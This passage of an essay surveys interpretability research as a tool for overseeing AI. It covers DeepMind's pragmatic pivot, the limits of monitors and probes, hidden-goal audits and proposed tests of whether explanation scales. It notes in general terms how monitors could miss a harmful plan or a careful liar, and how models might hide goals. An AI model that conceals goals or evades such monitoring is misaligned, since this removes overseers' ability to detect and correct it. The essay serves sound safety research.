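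After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose. The study only compared four players' scores before and after, so practice or luck may explain some of the improvement. Still, the players' comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves, and the study is good evidence that people can gain at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge.

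The study that taught grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero doesn't show how much people can learn from such a program. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another program, so the grandmasters never saw the ones they were most likely to find too hard. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players alive. A player who learns to find AlphaZero's move has learned something useful about chess, but may not know what led the program to choose it.

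### Complete understanding or useful tools

The field's most ambitious aim is full reverse engineering, which would recover a network's algorithms in enough detail for people to know what it would do and why. Google DeepMind's team used to pursue something close to this but announced in late 2025 that it had stopped. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July that he no longer expected full reverse engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he argued for choosing a concrete safety problem and measuring whether a tool helps solve it.

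The team gives three reasons. Sparse dictionaries leave errors that nobody knows how to interpret. Networks often compensate when a researcher switches off a component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Modern agents reason at length and use software tools many times, so explaining how a model chose one word covers a tiny part of what it did. The team doesn't rule out full reverse engineering, but it thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by starting with simple methods. Its preferred example is Sonnet 4.5, where a pattern from one pair of prompts worked and sparse dictionaries did no better.

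Wiblin describes the new hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. If a harmful plan involved three concepts and a tool had an independent 19% chance of missing each one, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time, which would make it a valuable monitor. But the misses would probably not be independent, because a plan that involved one concept people lack words for might well involve others.

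In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one critic argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what his theory would be good for. The critic thinks much of the field has given up on understanding intelligence well enough to solve alignment. A defender of the pragmatic approach answered that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging research by its effect on a chosen measure. The DeepMind team itself warns that a lie detector that caught only explicit admissions would do well in tests but fail against a careful liar.

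Others doubt both approaches. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the quest for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" in the title of a 2025 article. According to the critic on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others no longer think a fundamental understanding of intelligence is a plausible goal and have never expected partial tools to be enough.

The pragmatic team seems right about where the useful results have come from so far. But while partial tools can provide a monitor that catches more misbehaviour, they can't demonstrate that a model has no hidden goal. A developer whose system could do irreversible harm may still need that demonstration, even though it is out of reach.

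In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI judged from their 25 expert interviews that methods for examining internals were promising but "not yet mature enough to compensate for degradation elsewhere". They found that developers were starting to use probes in real products, while more advanced techniques remained experimental. The experts disagreed about how far future models will rely on concepts that humans don't have. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that internal representations are readable in today's systems but may not remain so.

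That judgement came two months before the Jacobian lens, but the lens doesn't overturn it. Although the lens takes little compute and works on large models, it would give an overseer who no longer had a model's written reasoning only a list of single words, with no explanation of how they fit together.

### Evidence on whether explanation keeps up

For a fair test, researchers could draw 200 prompts at random from real use, rather than choosing ones that are easy to explain, and give a team a fixed number of hours to explain the model's answer to each. Someone else would then choose changes to the prompt or to the activations, and the team would predict their effects. A second team would predict the effects of the prompt changes without seeing the internals, since people can often guess what a model will do from its behaviour alone.

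Repeating this for several generations of models, with the best tools available each time, would address the dispute about size directly. If the team that saw the internals beat the other by 20 percentage points on one generation, 21 on the next and 19 on the one after, explanation would be keeping up with larger models. If its lead fell from 20 points to 10 and then to 2, Pachocki's pessimism would look justified. The researchers would also have to report how much computing the explanations required, because a method that needs 100 times as much for each new generation will soon be impractical.

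Overseers also need to know whether these tools find problems that behaviour doesn't reveal. A better version of the 2025 hidden-goal audit would withhold the training data from the investigators, use models of the size companies release, let the flaws develop gradually over a full training run, and include models with no planted flaw. If the tools repeatedly found flaws that every other method missed, they could begin to replace the written reasoning that overseers are losing.

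Researchers could help answer the question of alien ideas by repeating the AlphaZero study without discarding the concepts that seemed hard to teach. They could record what share of the concepts experts eventually learn, then do the same with stronger programs and in subjects such as mathematics. A steady share would suggest that people can follow much of what better systems discover, while a falling one would suggest that Yampolskiy's comparison to a five-year-old is fair.
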